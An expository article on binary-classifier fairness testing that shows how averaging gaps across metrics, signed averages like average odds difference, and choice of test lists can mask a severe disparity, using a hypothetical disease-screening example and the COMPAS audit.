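# How averaging fairness tests can hide severe bias on one of them

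## Fairness tests and distance from parity

A binary classifier is a model that sorts people into two classes, such as ill and healthy, or high and low risk of reoffending. A fairness test compares one statistic of its decisions, such as the share of ill people it detects, between groups such as women and men. Developers and auditors use these tests to check a single model or to choose between several. A hospital might have four candidate models for a screening program and six tests for each, which gives twenty-four results. Usually no candidate is the most equal on every test, so the hospital needs a rule for combining the results. A common rule is to measure how far each result is from equality, average those distances for each model, and choose the model with the smallest average. But an average can hide a severe disparity on one test.

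### The confusion matrix and its tests

Most fairness tests start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with the truth. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people from each of two groups for a disease. The base rate, the share of a group that has the disease, is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

| | Group 1, ill | Group 1, healthy | Group 2, ill | Group 2, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
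| Model marks positive | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 240 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Model marks negative | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 60 false negatives | 640 true negatives |

Six rates follow from these counts (TP, FP, TN and FN abbreviate the four kinds of cell).

| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
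| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.80 | 0.914 | 0.114 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source testing toolkit, treats a disparity here as a sign of allocation harm, meaning that one group gets less of whatever a positive mark brings. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that the test ignores who is truly ill. A model can pass even if it selects accurately in one group and poorly in the other, as long as the percentages match. A model that flagged exactly the ill people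 would fail, because it would flag half of group 1 and 30 percent of group 2.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two replacements. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates; when they differ, ill people in one group go undetected more often. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so it also detects when false alarms fall mostly on one group. Auditors sometimes test only for equal false positive rates, which is called predictive equality.

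Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, meaning that people the model marks positive are equally likely to be ill in each group. A gap means that a positive result is weaker evidence of illness in one group than in the other. Comparing negative results in the same way shows whether one group is falsely reassured more often. Among people the hypothetical model clears, 20 percent in group 1 are ill, compared with about 9 percent in group 2. Equal accuracy is a coarser test than any of these because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as the same error.

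Calibration applies to models that output a score instead of a yes or no. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same fraction turn out to be ill in each group. Otherwise, a given score overstates the risk of one group relative to the other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, although the two are similar. If two groups have different spreads of scores above the same cutoff, their positive predictive values can differ even though each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

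*Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a package for the statistical language R, sorts the tests into three families. Independence covers selection rates. Separation covers error rates among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency covers the true outcomes of people with the same prediction.

### From a test result to a gap

A test can compare two groups' rates by subtracting or dividing. Parity is the result when the rates are equal, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The gap is the absolute distance from parity. For selection rates, the gap is the absolute difference between the groups, which *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses as a continuous score of unfairness.

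Differences between groups can cancel out when averaged unless their signs are dropped first. For *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) trained a model on German credit records after balancing the data by sex. The model's true positive rates for men and women differed by 8.9 percentage points in one direction, and its false positive rates differed by 16.7 points in the other. These differences average 3.9 points if the signs are kept and 12.8 if they are dropped. In a GitHub discussion about how to code equalized odds, one developer was "very surprised" that AIF360, a toolkit from IBM, let the differences cancel.

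For ratios, the distance from parity depends on the convention used. Fairlearn divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, which for the hypothetical model gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and a gap of 0.4. Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model* inverts any ratio below 1, which gives 1.67 and a gap of 0.67. The plain difference was 0.20. The same disparity can therefore enter an average as 0.20, 0.4 or 0.67, and an auditor who mixes conventions unintentionally weights the tests.

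A ratio with a fixed order and only a lower limit, such as the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, can also miss bias when a positive result is harmful. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, Yuan and Wang (2024) applied such a ratio to COMPAS, a risk score for US defendants. COMPAS passed because the disadvantaged group received more positive results, which are harmful to defendants.

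The ratio between two groups' rates also depends on whether one divides the rates themselves or their complements. True positive rates of 0.95 and 0.90 have a ratio of about 0.95, close to parity, but the matching miss rates, 0.05 and 0.10, have a ratio of 0.5. The difference is 0.05 either way. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) recommends against ratios because they grow very fast when positive outcomes are rare, and can signal heavy discrimination where there is almost none. That concern is fair, but differences can also mislead when rates are low. If 1 percent of one group and 2 percent of another are wrongly accused, the difference is only 0.01, even though the second group bears twice the risk.

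With more than two groups, a fairness test has to reduce many comparisons to one number. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. Oracle's default is the mean disparity over all subgroups, according to its *Fairness Metrics* guide. Equalized odds compares both true positive rates and false positive rates, and Fairlearn returns the larger of the two gaps unless the user asks for their mean. The result of a single test can therefore already be an average before it is combined with other tests.

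### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

The hypothetical model has equal true positive rates and equal positive predictive values, yet its false positive rates differ. This is not bad luck, and Chouldechova shows why with a short identity. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. By the definition of PPV, each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p) × N healthy people gives

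$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The false positive rate is (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.086 for group 2. The two calculations differ only in the base rate, but group 1's false positive rate is more than twice as high. Better training data or a better algorithm can change PPV and TPR, but the identity holds for any values they take.

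*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score with the same two base rates, 50 and 30 percent, and finds that no single threshold closes the gap in error rates. A separate threshold for each group can equalize the error rates, but then two people with the same score may get different decisions.

Suppose the hospital still insists on equalized odds and achieves it by raising group 2's false positive rate to 0.20. The model now produces 140 false positives in group 2 instead of 60 and detects no additional illness. Both error-rate gaps are zero, but group 2's positive predictive value has dropped to 240/380, or 0.63, so predictive parity, which used to hold, fails by 0.17. Group 2 is worse off, and group 1 is no better off. A gap measures only the difference between two groups, so it can shrink because one of them becomes worse off.

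Demographic parity clashes with equalized odds in the same way. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the altered model that is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The product is zero only if the base rates match or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model flags healthy people at the same rate as ill ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example of this second case. A bank's classifier preselects 30 percent of experienced workers and 30 percent of young ones, whether or not they would repay. It passes both tests perfectly but is no better than a lottery. Its positive predictive values therefore equal the base rates of repayment, which are 33 percent for experienced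 workers and 10 percent for young ones.

The standard result for scores comes from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). The paper considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and so do truly negative people. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, and let x and y be the average scores of positive and negative people, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x < 1, this rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is a perfect score. The paper also proves an approximate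 version, in which small gaps on all three conditions require base rates that are nearly equal or prediction that is nearly perfect.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that the conflict holds between any two of the three families. When base rates differ, no score that carries any predictive signal, short of a perfect one, satisfies two of independence, separation and sufficiency at once. Their main theorem goes further. If the data of two groups differ at all, then a model that passes every test on a finite list still fails some other test, and this is true even with equal base rates. I would not read too much into that for a working audit, 

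since the further test need not correspond to any harm that a patient or a regulator would recognize. It does rule out treating a row of zeros as a certificate of fairness.

Chouldechova's identity allows one exception. If PPV is 1 in both groups, the model raises no false alarms, and the true positive rates can match even though the model misses some ill people. Selection rates and negative predictive values still differ. So when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot normally have zero gaps on every measure in the list, and any score that combines the gaps trades one against another.

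### The average gap

Suppose an auditor runs K tests on a model. Write r_k for the result of test k and r*_k for its parity value, 0 or 1. The average gap is

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad g_k = |r_k - r^*_k|$$

The average gap gives each of the K tests the same weight, 1/K. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) is the average gap for two tests, one on true positive rates and one on false positive rates. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines a more general combination, in which each fairness measure has its own weight.

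Across the six rates in the table, the average gap is 0.085 for the original screening model and 0.065 for the altered model. The altered model therefore appears fairer, despite its 80 extra false alarms. If the auditor tests only true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values, the average gaps are 0.038 for the original model and 0.056 for the altered one, so the original appears fairer. The ranking depends on which tests the auditor averages.

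People still want a single number because a developer with dozens of candidates needs a way to rank them. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 fairness measures into one overall score to compare models that both interpret and generate images. Outside fairness, *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) ranks medical classifiers by the plain mean of eight performance and reliability metrics. The equal weighting is meant to avoid favoring accuracy over reliability, but five of the metrics measure reliability or loss and only three measure classification performance, so reliability and loss make up five-eighths of the score.

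Agarwal and colleagues observe that many organizations deploy off-the-shelf systems without the money or expertise to test them. They propose that a neutral body certify these systems using a standard procedure and a common scale. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has since put a combined score into a national standard. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) presents it as a way to evaluate fairness "at a glance."

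## How the average hides a severe gap

### One gap among K tests

A gap of size M on one of K tests adds M/K to a model's average gap. A gap of 0.40 adds 0.067 over six tests and 0.02 over twenty. Over the 60 measures that Zhao and colleagues use, it would add less than 0.007, though their score is based on a model's distance from an ideal point rather than a plain average.

If the average gap over K tests is ḡ, the largest gap can be as high as K × ḡ, because the other gaps might all be zero. For example, the average over ten tests is 0.05 if every gap is 0.05, but also if nine gaps are zero and one is 0.50.

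Suppose an auditor accepts any model whose average gap is at most 0.1. With two tests, a model fails whenever either gap is above 0.2. With ten tests, no single gap is enough to fail a model, because the difference between two rates is at most 1, which adds only 0.1 to the average. An auditor who adds tests to be thorough therefore makes it easier for a model with one severe gap to pass, unless the added tests also show large gaps.

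Averaging also lets small improvements on several tests count as much as a large improvement on one. With six tests, cutting one gap from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers the average as much as cutting each of the other five by 0.06. The first change could get many more ill people treated, while patients might not notice the second.

### The screening example

Two hypothetical models, A and B, screen 1,000 people from each of two groups for a disease. In each group, 50 people have the disease, so the base rate is 0.05.

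| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, group 1 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 900 |
| Model A, group 2 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 922 |
| Model B, group 1 | 42 | 8 | 100 | 850 |
| Model B, group 2 | 37 | 13 | 190 | 760 |

The six tests give the following results, with gaps calculated from unrounded rates.

| Test | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | A's gap | B, group 1 | B, group 2 | B's gap |
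|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.095 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 0.085 |
| True positive rate | 0.900 | 0.500 | **0.400** | 0.840 | 0.740 | 0.100 |
| False positive rate | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.095 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.002 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.133 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.021 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.007 |
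| Accuracy | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.002 | 0.892 | 0.797 | 0.095 |
| Average gap | | | **0.082** | | | **0.086** |

A hospital that chooses the model with the smallest average gap will choose model A. That model misses 10% of the ill people in group 1 and 50% of those in group 2. Model B misses 16% (8 of 50) in group 1 and 26% (13 of 50) in group 2.

Model A's gap in true positive rates is 0.30 larger than model B's, but its other five gaps add up to 0.090, which is 0.325 less than B's 0.415. A's total is therefore 0.025 lower than B's, and its average is 0.004 lower. Calling so small a difference a tie, as a careful auditor might, would also mislead the hospital, because an ill person in group 2 has a 50 percent chance of detection under one model and a 74 percent chance under the other.

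The hospital also can't blame model A's gap on the conflict between fairness tests, because that conflict arises when base rates differ, and the two groups have equal base rates here. A model that treated group 2 exactly as model A treats group 1 would have a gap of zero on all six tests.

Model B raises 290 false alarms, compared with 78 for model A. Of these, 190 are in group 2, where only 37 of the 227 people it marks positive are ill. Across both groups, it detects 79 ill people to model A's 70, so each additional detection comes with about 24 additional false alarms. Many hospitals would accept that if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but if it is a risky biopsy, some would not and might reasonably prefer model A. The average gap doesn't help them choose, because it doesn't measure how a biopsy or a missed illness affects a patient.

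### Why a rare disease keeps the other gaps small

Although all six tests use the same table of counts, model A's severe gap in detection barely shows up in the other five, mainly because the disease is rare.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the difference between two groups' selection rates into a part for ill people and a part for healthy people. When both groups have the same base rate p, their formula reduces to

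$$\text{selection-rate difference} = p \times \text{TPR difference} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR difference}$$

For model A, the selection-rate gap is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.023 = 0.020 + 0.022 = 0.042. The 40-point gap in detection adds only two percentage points to it because only 5% of each group is ill. If half of each group were ill, the same detection gap would add 20 points.

For accuracy, the second term changes sign, because a higher false positive rate means more errors. The two terms then nearly cancel (0.020 − 0.022 = −0.002). Model A misses 20 more ill people in group 2 than in group 1 but raises 22 fewer false alarms. Both kinds of error count equally toward accuracy, so accuracy is slightly higher in group 2, even though the model misses half the ill people in that group.

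The negative predictive value has little room to vary. Even a model that cleared everybody would score 0.95, because 95 percent of people are healthy. Among the people model A clears, 0.6 percent are ill in group 1 and 2.6 percent in group 2. The risk is almost five times as high in group 2, but the gap in negative predictive value is only 0.021.

The positive predictive value is about the same in both groups for a different reason. Group 2 has about 44 percent fewer true positives and 44 percent fewer false positives than group 1, as if the hospital had thrown away 44 percent of group 2's positive results at random. Discarding results at random doesn't change the proportion of ill people among the remaining positives, so this test gives a gap near zero however many results the hospital discards.

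The original ranking depended on the disease being rare. If half of each group were ill and each model's true positive and false positive rates stayed the same, model A's average gap would rise from 0.082 to 0.178, while model B's would fall slightly, from 0.086 to 0.082. The hospital would then choose B, even though neither model would treat ill people or healthy people any differently than before.

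Rivas and Frank also prove that the selection-rate gap can be zero while the true-positive-rate gap is any size. Model A could reach perfect demographic parity by wrongly flagging 42 more healthy people in group 2, without detecting any more ill people.

### The COMPAS audit

The same thing happens with real data. Yuan and Wang ran their fairness tests on COMPAS scores from Florida, using a 7,214-row dataset that the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published. They counted a medium or high risk score as a positive prediction and compared African-American defendants with everyone else. They found no formal guide on how large a gap is acceptable, so they borrowed a limit of 0.2 from the four-fifths rule.

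| What the test compares | Gap | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 0.26 | No |
| Selection rates among defendants with prior offenses | 0.25 | No |
| True positive rates | 0.23 | No |
| False positive rates | 0.22 | No |
| Positive predictive values | 0.06 | Yes |
| Negative predictive values | 0.06 | Yes |
| Reoffending among defendants with scores of 5 to 7 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Accuracy | 0.02 | Yes |
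| Average gap | 0.14 | Yes |

These are the eight distinct tests in the audit that use differences between rates. Yuan and Wang read them one at a time and concluded that COMPAS treated African-American defendants unfairly. If they had averaged the gaps and applied the same limit, COMPAS would have passed, even though it fails half the tests. Four of the gaps are between 0.22 and 0.26 and the other four are between 0.02 and 0.06, so none is near the average of 0.14.

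This also happens with age. When Yuan and Wang compared defendants over 45 with younger ones, the same four tests gave gaps from 0.21 to 0.28. The average of all eight gaps is 0.16, which would also pass.

No limit on the average can separate COMPAS from a model with eight gaps of 0.14, because their averages are the same. Lowering the limit on the average to 0.1 would fail COMPAS, but it would also fail the other model, even though none of that model's gaps breaks the limit for a single test.

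The division between failed and passed tests follows a well-known dispute that Meding and Hagendorff (2023) recount in *Fairness Hacking*. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true because the groups' reoffending rates differ. Averaging both kinds of test gives a number in between, which depends on how many of each kind the auditor runs, and does not resolve the disagreement.

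### Signed gaps that cancel

The average gap drops the signs of the differences, but some common measures keep them. One is the average odds difference, which AIF360 defines as

$$\text{AOD} = \frac{(\text{FPR}_2 - \text{FPR}_1) + (\text{TPR}_2 - \text{TPR}_1)}{2}$$

where group 2 is the group that the auditor treats as unprivileged. According to the toolkit's documentation, a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds." This is wrong. For model B the formula gives (0.095 − 0.100)/2, or about −0.003, although neither error rate is equal. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, a function in another testing library, uses the same formula and treats anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable. Model B passes easily.

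Model B detects a smaller share of ill people in group 2 than in group 1, and it wrongly flags a larger share of healthy people. These harms cancel in the average because the first lowers the true positive rate and the second raises the false positive rate. The average odds difference is zero whenever the sum of these two rates is the same in both groups. A model that is less accurate for one group tends to have a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate for that group, so the measure can miss one of the most common kinds of bias.

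In an extreme case, a model might correctly classify 95 percent of both the ill and the healthy people in group 1, but only 25 percent of each in group 2. The true positive rates are then 0.95 and 0.25, and the false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.75. From group 1 to group 2, these rates change by −0.70 and +0.70, which average to zero. If half of each group is ill, the selection rates are also equal, at 0.5. Meding and Hagendorff simulated a model whose accuracy differed by 0.7 between two groups and applied twelve metrics to it. Three of them showed no bias: average odds, selection rates, and base rates (which do not depend on the model's decisions).

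Cancellation also occurs in real patient data. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) trained models on 297 heart disease records and compared older patients with younger ones. One model used reweighing, which gives training examples different weights to reduce bias. Across 25 runs, its median difference in true positive rates was +0.13, and its median difference in false positive rates was −0.13. Its median average odds difference was −0.06, which would pass because it is inside AIF360's usual range of −0.1 to 0.1. The version that averages absolute values had a median of 0.106, which would narrowly fail.

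*FairBalance* (2021) notes that perfect equalized odds requires both an average odds difference of zero and a true-positive-rate difference of zero. The second condition prevents the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates from canceling each other out. Audit research still uses the average odds difference. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on how much data auditors need, adopts it for a public health case study so that false positives count as well as detections.

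AIF360's version with absolute differences gives 0.212 for model A and 0.097 for model B. It avoids the cancellation, but a small gap in one rate can still dilute a large gap in the other. When Fairlearn's developers discussed adding such an average, one of them objected that a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate. That developer generally advises calculating the two rates separately to make any trade-off explicit.

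Dropping the signs also discards the direction of a disparity. Rivas and Frank trained small neural networks to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they trained some of the networks with a limit on the selection-rate gap between men and women. That limit cut the average selection-rate gap across three runs from 18.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The true positive rate had been 8.7 points higher for men, and it became 8.7 points higher for women. If an auditor averages the sizes of these two gaps, the result falls from 13.5 to 9.4 points, which looks like general progress even though the gap in true positive rates is just as large and now disadvantages men. Reporting each difference with its sign would reveal the reversal, but averaging the signed differences would not, because the positive and negative values would partly cancel.

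### Tests that overlap

The average gap gives each test the same weight, but some tests measure the same disparity, so the average counts it more than once. The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate, so the two rates always have the same size gap between groups. The error rate duplicates accuracy in this way, and the false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) duplicates the positive predictive value. Yuan and Wang's audit has a ninth difference test, mean difference, which compares average predictions. When predictions are yes or no, this is the same as comparing selection rates, and both gaps are 0.26.

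A duplicate test doubles the weight of one disparity and reduces the weight of every other. Repeating a large gap raises the average, while repeating a small one lowers it and makes a severe gap elsewhere harder to notice.

Other tests tend to rise and fall together, though they are not identical. Majumder and colleagues studied this for 26 metrics that AIF360 calculates from a classifier's predictions. They used seven datasets covering income, reoffending, credit, heart disease, bank marketing, student grades and survival on the Titanic. On each dataset, they trained an ordinary logistic regression, a second one after reweighing the training data, and a classifier that optimizes fairness during training. They repeated the training 25 times with different splits of the data.

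They then calculated how strongly each pair of metrics rose and fell together, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of results instead of their sizes. A clustering algorithm joined the most similar metrics first, then joined the resulting groups until all the metrics were in one tree. The researchers cut the tree where the groups were most stable, which left seven clusters.

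| Cluster | Number of metrics | Share of an equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in true and false positive rates, false negative rates and selection rates, and signed average odds | 8 | 31% |
| Inequality between groups in an index of individual outcomes | 6 | 23% |
| Error rates and false omission rates | 4 | 15% |
| Inequality in the same index across individuals | 3 | 12% |
| Absolute average odds and a measure of bias amplification | 2 | 8% |
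| False discovery rates | 2 | 8% |
| The overall selection rate | 1 | 4% |

An auditor who averaged all 26 would give the first cluster four times the weight of false discovery rates without deciding that it matters four times as much.

The second cluster causes the opposite problem. Its six metrics came out "fair" in 40 of 42 cases, and Majumder and colleagues found that they hardly changed when the data changed. On the COMPAS data, ordinary logistic regression had a median true-positive-rate gap of 0.273, far above AIF360's limit of 0.1. The six metrics had medians of 0.002 or 0.088. Averaging all seven numbers gives 0.065, which is well within the limit and hides the severe gap.

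Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding what kind of fairness matters and then running one test from each relevant cluster. This would reduce double counting, but it is risky in the screening example. Their largest cluster contains the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and selection rates, which are 0.400, 0.023 and 0.042 for model A. A hospital that kept only the selection-rate test would discard the one result that reveals the problem, the gap in true positive rates. Two tests can correlate across many models and still disagree about a particular one. In the paper's own results, the income model failed on true positive rates and passed on false positive rates, while the credit model did the reverse. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one metric is risky when tests within a cluster disagree, and that the clusters depend on their choice of models, similarity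 measure and cutoff.

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) grouped the tests differently in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, which examined the same six tests as the screening example. They first listed every possible pair of confusion matrices for 56 people, about 553 million pairs, and calculated how often each test gave each result, without training models. The tests formed three pairs: selection rate with accuracy, true positive rate with false positive rate, and positive with negative predictive value. Within each pair, the distributions of results were either identical or mirror images. Majumder and colleagues had put selection rates in the same cluster as true and false positive rates, and separated the metrics for the two predictive values.

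The teams disagree partly because they measured different things, and two tests can have the same distribution without rising and falling together. But correlations also vary. In *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) estimated them for 16 metrics by training thousands of models on resampled data. The correlations changed with the dataset and the type of model, and were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the clusters found in one study fit another system.

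Overlap between fairness tests can confuse specialists too. The differences between two groups in true positive rates and in false negative rates always have the same size and opposite signs, so shrinking one gap shrinks the other equally. Anahideh and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between these differences, but wrongly warn that reducing one will worsen the other.

Brzezinski and colleagues also found that when positives became rare, gaps in selection rate and accuracy were the most stable, while gaps in true-positive rate became less reliable. Sampling error is a reason for caution about small groups of ill people, but a stable test can still miss a severe gap. In the screening example, model A's gaps are only 0.042 in selection rate and 0.002 in accuracy, and they would be that small even if every rate were known exactly.

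### Choosing the list of tests

Whoever writes the list of tests can change the average without changing the model. The two screening models show how little it takes.

| Tests in the average | Model A | Model B | Smaller average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | 0.082 | 0.086 | A |
| The six plus error rate, false discovery rate and base rate | 0.055 | 0.083 | A |
| The six plus false negative rate | 0.127 | 0.088 | B |
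| The six without positive predictive value | 0.098 | 0.076 | B |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | 0.212 | 0.097 | B |
| Selection rate, positive predictive value and accuracy | 0.015 | 0.104 | A |

Every test in the table is standard. A supplier selling model A could add three metrics to the average and advertise one-third less bias, even though two of them are duplicates and the other compares base rates, which are equal here whatever the model does. A competitor selling model B could reverse the ranking by adding one duplicate, the false negative rate.

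The COMPAS verdict can change in the same way. The eight distinct tests average 0.14. If an auditor adds the duplicate mean difference and leaves out accuracy, calibration and negative predictive value, the resulting six tests average 0.21, and COMPAS fails.

Meding and Hagendorff call the deliberate version of this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want. The kind closest to this case is trying many fairness metrics and reporting only a convenient one. Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated it with a model that predicts how much medical care people use. On race, four of twelve metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) similarly warns that, with only one metric, the same kind of result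 from an attempt to reduce bias can look like a clear success or like almost no effect.

Averaging makes such manipulation harder to detect. When a developer reports only one favorable metric, a reader can ask for the ones left out. With an average, the developer can include the worst result and add tests that show little bias, which improves the score and makes the report look more complete.

An average can hide a severe gap even when nobody intends it to. According to Majumder and colleagues, AIF360 offers 45 fairness metrics and Fairlearn 16. A hospital that averages whatever its software calculates is in effect letting the software's developers decide how much each disparity counts. Majumder and colleagues ran 26 metrics on the COMPAS data, and 14 came out "unfair" and 12 "fair," so a list of a dozen metrics could make the system look entirely fair or entirely unfair, depending on which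 were chosen.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing metrics in advance and justifying the choice, for example by a theory of justice. They also want anyone who calculates further metrics to explain why any of the results were dismissed. Fixing the list beforehand prevents an auditor from adjusting it once the results are in, but it does not protect against dilution. Even if the hospital had chosen its six tests in good faith before seeing either model, it would still have chosen model A by looking for the smallest average. If it had combined the same six results using a rule such as the root mean square or the largest gap, it would have chosen model B.

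## Other ways of combining the tests

The same six gaps for each screening model can lead the hospital to either model, depending on the combining rule.

| Combining rule | Model A | Model B | The hospital chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.082 | 0.086 | A |
| Geometric mean of 1 − gap (higher is better) | 0.904 | 0.913 | B |
| Root mean square | 0.165 | 0.094 | B |
| Largest gap | 0.400 | 0.133 | B |
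| Half the weight on the largest gap | 0.209 | 0.105 | B |
| Median gap | 0.022 | 0.095 | A |
| Number of gaps over 0.2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Number of gaps over 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Number of gaps over 0.05 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Veto on any gap over 0.2 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Tests with the smaller gap | 4 | 2 | A |
| Discard a model that is worse on every test | Stays | Stays | No choice |

These rules differ mainly in how far small gaps on some tests can make up for a large gap on another.

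### Compensation

Statisticians who rank countries have long faced this problem, because they also combine several measurements into one score, called a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls a rule compensatory if a large enough advantage on one criterion can offset a disadvantage on another. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although living conditions in the two would be very different.

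The average gap is fully compensatory, meaning that a one-point decrease in any gap offsets a one-point increase in any other, however large or small the gaps already are. This is why model A's five small gaps offset its failure to detect illness in group 2 in the average.

The handbook also explains that the weights in a weighted average set how much of one score can be traded for another, though they are often read as measures of importance. An auditor who weights six tests equally may mean only that all six matter, but the formula treats one more point of disparity in detection as offset by one less point of disparity in accuracy. The handbook adds that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and can hide the lack of any basis for choosing them.

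Adding up gaps also assumes that the harm from one does not depend on the others. According to the handbook, this assumption is doubtful for environmental damage, because in experiments four acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, in the screening program, model B's extra false alarms in group 2 could lead people there to distrust the program and skip their appointments. Its gaps in false alarms and detection would then do more harm together than their sum suggests.

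The best-known attempt to limit compensation is in the Human Development Index, the United Nations Development Programme's score for health, education and income. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean of the three. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the programme switched to a geometric mean so that the three would no longer be perfect substitutes. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) calls this arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* says that under the new formula, the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement there.

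The geometric mean is 2.14 for the handbook's uneven country and 6 for its even one. If the uneven country raises one of its low indicators by a point, its score rises by 19 percent, while the same improvement raises the even country's score by only 4 percent. The geometric mean therefore rewards improving the weakest area, and countries with a very weak area have a reason to prefer the old formula.

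*Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, criticized the change. It agreed that perfect substitution was dubious but objected that the geometric mean by itself substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A fairness auditor may want that effect, since limiting compensation is meant to make one very bad result lower the score. But how steeply the score should fall is a value judgment, and the geometric mean fixes the rate without anyone having made that judgment.

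### The geometric mean of what?

An auditor who applies the index's formula to gaps will make masking worse. The geometric mean of K numbers is the K-th root of their product, so the smallest numbers pull it down the most. Small numbers are bad results in the index, whereas small gaps are good results. The geometric mean of model A's six gaps is 0.018, compared with 0.065 for model B. A single gap of zero would make the whole score zero, the score for perfect fairness, even if the other five gaps were very large.

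The auditor must first turn each gap into a score that falls as the disparity grows:

$$G = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-g_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

Now a gap of 1 on any test makes the combined score zero. Model A scores 0.904 and model B scores 0.913, so the hospital chooses B.

The margin is small because this formula is close to a plain average unless a gap is near 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each gap g adds −ln(1 − g). A gap of 0.10 adds 0.105, and a gap of 0.40 adds 0.511, only about 28 percent more than the 0.40 it counts as under the average. Model A's supplier could undo the reversal by padding the list with error rate, false discovery rate and base rate. With the resulting nine tests, model A scores 0.935 and model B 0.916.

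### Raising the exponent

The generalized mean gives the auditor more control over compensation, through an exponent p:

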